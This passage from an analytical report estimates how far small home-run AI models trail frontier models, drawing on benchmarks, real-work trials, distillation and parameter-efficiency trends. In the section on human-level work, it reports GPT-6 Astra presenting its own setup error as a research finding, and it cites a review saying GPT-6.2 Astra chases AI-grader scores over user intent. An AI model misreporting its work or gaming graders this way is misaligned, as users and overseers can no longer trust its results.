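Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. At 2.2 points a month, tuning that added 10 points to a small model's GPQA Diamond score would make the lag look four or five months shorter.

Some of the scores in Epoch AI's data do look odd when set side by side:

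| Model | Parameters | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not published | May 2024 | 49% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | August 2025 | 62% | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 4 billion | August 2025 | 61% | 52% |

Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scores well above GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but far below it on MMLU-Pro. Tuning could explain this, but so could the difference between the tests. Long reasoning, which a developer can teach a small model, helps on GPQA Diamond, while MMLU-Pro depends more on broad knowledge. Either way, anyone who saw only the GPQA Diamond score would expect too much of the model.

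Factual recall separates large and small models more clearly. OpenAI's SimpleQA test asks short questions with a single correct answer, which the model has to answer from memory. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o answers about 38% correctly and gpt-oss-20b about 7%, although gpt-oss-20b is 13 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-20b also answered most of the remaining questions incorrectly instead of saying it didn't know. Users may rarely notice this weakness when the model is reasoning about a document they provide, but they will notice it often if they ask about minor historical figures or an obscure programming library.

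LMArena's results also support this, since its voters write their own questions and it shows the longest lag of the four measures. Developers can still tune for it by training a model to write in a style that voters like. Epoch AI used ratings that correct for style, but no such correction is perfect.

New questions offer another check. GDPval is a public set of professional tasks that OpenAI released, and Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has extended it with tasks of its own. Every frontier model in its comparison scored lower on the extended set:

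| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extended set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why all the scores fell, but they don't as easily explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. That change suggests that the public scores exaggerated some models' abilities more than others'. The score of Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, fell the most, as expected if small models gain most from tuning. But this is a single case, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

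Many benchmarks also have faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI recently looked at eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. The other four had not published enough information for a verdict.

### Placing the home models of late 2026

The models that people now run on gaming cards are newer than any in Epoch AI's comparison. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B take up about 15 and 17 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter, so both load on a 24-gigabyte card, and a 32-gigabyte card leaves room for longer texts. They can do some multi-step work. In the customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B solved about two-thirds of the telecom problems even at 4 bits.

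If home models still lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, the best ones in December 2026 match the frontier models of some time between December 2025 and June 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how much paid work they could do. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, such as reports, logos, audio editing and architectural models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with the professional's version, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

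A home model that trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months would therefore complete between 3% and 16% of the projects. This range is projected from the lag, not measured in a test. The true figure may well be lower, because many of the projects involve images, sound or 3D models, which Epoch AI's four measures barely cover. The July agents also used better software than the earlier ones, though a home user could adopt similar software.

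Frontier models have since scored higher. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report on the ranking of 10 November, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The freelancers had needed an average of 29 hours per project. The agents were allowed up to 24 hours, in which an RTX 5090 could generate about 5 million tokens.

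A few months' lag matters most when the best models have only just become able to do a task. Mantell and Stewart give the example of the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. Models half a year behind would have seemed nearly useless at the game in one test and nearly perfect in the next.

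Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its Intelligence Index since Epoch AI's comparison, so old and new scores can't be compared directly. GPT-5 scored 69 in August 2025. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the leading models were tied at 62 in November 2026 when Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting. A small model's score of 51 from the summer of 2025 therefore doesn't show how close it is to the current leaders.

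Open-weight models in general have a shorter lag than home models, though people also confuse the two. Epoch AI put the general lag at about four months in May 2026. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, and Mantell and Stewart give 6 to 7 months as of October. These estimates include models of any size, and the largest, such as Kimi K3, need a rack of accelerators, so the estimates are relevant to a company or government that can rent one. For a person with a gaming PC, the lag also includes the time until an equally good model appears in a small enough size.

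### Whether any existing model is at human level

The hardware that a model runs on puts an upper limit on the hardware needed for human-level AI only if the model is at human level. Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For each task, it listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model that met all of them could take over the task.

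Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. Someone has to find and fix the mistakes, which can take much of the time the model saved. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones.

Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement that a test with fixed answers would rarely reveal. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same job made a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as programming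 than on open-ended work.

Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could already usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. The institute now partly automates that task.

In November the institute repeated the trial with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

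By this standard, no existing model, large or small, can do a remote professional's job on any machine. We therefore can't use today's models to measure directly how much hardware an AI that could do the job would need.

The standard is demanding, though, because Epoch AI's staff know its style and methods. Many competent professionals from elsewhere would probably fail some of the same tasks on their first day. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, comes closer to calling Fable 5.2 human-level. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he thinks the model is "almost" there. He had it turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console, without public instructions, and it succeeded at the first attempt. But he also finds areas within many tasks where it is much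 worse than people, and his definition doesn't cover most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

Developers' own results are less useful for judging how capable a model is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a new record on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, but OpenAI chose which results to present. Thezvi's review describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If that is right, tests with human judges deserve more weight for this model.

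Models do even worse on longer projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones did the obvious work but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A model running at home would also have to read the files in small batches and discard most of what it had read, because an RTX 5090 holding an 18-gigabyte model has room for only about 45,000 tokens with a conventional cache.

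Even a perfect score on most of these tests would not settle how capable a model is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark of professional tasks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, while an employee also has to work out what needs doing and talk to the people who want it done.

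### How distillation makes small models better

Epoch AI gives three reasons why home models keep up as well as they do. Developers of open-weight models have increased their computing power about as fast as companies with closed models have, gaming cards can hold larger models than before, and developers have learned to train small models on the output of large ones (distillation).

When a language model writes a token, it first calculates a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary training shows the model a text and adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. In distillation, the small model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of the large one (the teacher). The training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

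loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose a text reads "She took an umbrella because it looked like" and continues with "rain". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "rain" came next. The teacher might give "rain" 80%, "a" 12% and "snow" 2%, so the student also learns how likely other continuations are. It gets more information from each token and therefore needs fewer tokens.

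This version requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models mostly don't share. A simpler version needs only text. The teacher writes solutions to many problems, the developer removes those with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as if a person had written them.

DeepSeek used the simpler version to make its reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 4 points, from 70% to 74%, although the 14-billion-parameter model gained 10.

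Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on just 1,000 worked solutions from a larger model, and the result, s1-32B, scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. Those solutions can't contain much of the knowledge the exam requires, so they must mainly have taught the model to reason at length with what it already knew.

Distillation also helps explain why home models lag the frontier by months rather than many years. Once a large model can solve a hard problem and write down the steps, developers can train a small model on those steps instead of rediscovering the solution. The large model generally has to come first, however, so distillation alone will not put a small model at the frontier. Several companies also hide their models' reasoning from users, which can slow distillation.

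### How fast the requirement falls

The most direct measure of progress for someone with limited memory is the number of parameters needed for a fixed score. Xiao and colleagues, a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, call their version of this measure capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference family of models would need to get the same score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. If a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every three and a half months, a trend they named the densing law. It implies that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves at the same rate, falling by a factor of about 11 each year.

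The law averages over several tests, and the rate can vary a lot between them. In Epoch AI's data on small models, the smallest model to score around 61% on GPQA Diamond had 33 billion parameters in January 2025 and 4 billion by August, which is three halvings in a little over six months. Over the same period, the smallest model to reach 74% on MMLU-Pro went from 15 billion parameters to 8 billion, which is less than one halving. Two tests and a handful of models are too few to establish a rate, but model size fell more slowly on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on broad knowledge.

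The price of a given level of performance has fallen about as fast as the number of parameters needed for it has under the densing law. In late 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token. The lowest price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, answering a GPQA Diamond question at 81% accuracy cost 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

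PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's finding that the price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is about a 19-fold drop per year, though it counts only the price per token.

But a lower price doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs less hardware, because sellers can also cut prices by accepting lower profits, buying better chips or batching more users together. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model had just reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports their suggestion that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. The slower rate, which is less than fivefold a year, is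 therefore probably a better guide to how fast sellers' costs are falling.

In a 2025 study of benchmark prices, Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these other influences. They first found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price about 3-fold a year.

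Even this figure is the wrong measure for a gaming card, because a model can become cheaper to run while needing more memory. If developers replace a conventional 70-billion-parameter model with a mixture-of-experts model that has 300 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion at a time, the arithmetic falls to a seventh and the price also falls, but the memory requirement more than quadruples. The densing law is based on parameter count, so it is more relevant to a card's owner.

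Estimates of training efficiency bear even less directly on this question. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Aaron Scher of MIRI later looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, though he described his analysis as quick and possibly mistaken. He was measuring how little computing power developers need to reach a level that others have already reached, including what they do after the main training run.

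Neither estimate translates into a hardware requirement for inference. The computing power needed for training depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters, so a developer can reduce it by using fewer tokens, but a model of the same size takes just as much computing power to run. A developer can also train a smaller model on more tokens, which can take more computing power in training but less in use. DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Both models answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Llama 3 therefore took more computing power to train for a similar score, but it needs only about a ninth of the memory and arithmetic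 to run.

### From a trillion parameters to 32 billion

The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, while a gaming card can comfortably hold about 32 billion at 4 bits. Going from a trillion to 32 billion takes about five halvings. If the densing law holds, the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months, so five halvings take about 17 months. A gaming card could then run the equal of a late-2026 trillion-parameter model by about May 2028.

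This could be too pessimistic. Epoch AI measured a lag of only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and some of those frontier models were probably very large. A trillion-parameter mixture of experts is also less capable than a conventional model of that size. A common way to estimate the equivalent conventional size is to multiply the total parameters by the active parameters and take the square root. For Mistral Large 4, this gives about 230 billion parameters. Getting from there to 32 billion takes fewer than three halvings, which shortens the wait to about ten months.

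There are stronger reasons to think it could be too optimistic. Xiao and colleagues measured density with public benchmarks, so any tuning of small models to those benchmarks inflates the trend. Much of the recent improvement came from introducing distillation and training models to reason at length. Developers can refine these methods, but they can't repeat the gain from introducing them. If the number of parameters needed fell only as fast as the cost in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a 32-fold reduction would take a little over three years. The 4-bit version that fits on the card may also do somewhat worse than the original model, whose score counted towards the trend.

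Above all, factual knowledge takes up space. At about 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can store up to 250 gigabytes of facts and a 32-billion-parameter model only 8. A good training method can teach a small model to reason as well as a large one did, because a method of reasoning takes little space compared with the cases it applies to, but it can't fit 250 gigabytes of unrelated facts into 8. The trillion-parameter model may not have filled its capacity, and many of its facts are of no use to most people, so the loss may be smaller than the difference in capacity. Still, as models get smaller, scores that depend on knowledge should stop improving before those that depend on reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's SimpleQA results seem to be an early example.

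Eight gigabytes is slightly less than Byrnes's original guess for everything an adult has learned, and far below his later limit of 100 gigabytes. A person with 8 gigabytes of knowledge could still be a good scientist if it were the right knowledge. Developers could try to choose what a small model stores, for example by training a separate model for each profession.

A model can also look facts up instead of storing them. A PC's disk can hold an encyclopaedia and a large technical library, which the model can search, reading a few thousand tokens at a time. This works well when the user asks for a specific fact, but less well when the model has to notice that a fact is relevant, because it can't search for something it doesn't know exists. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to look it up, and a search for the patient's symptoms will return many diseases that are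 more common.
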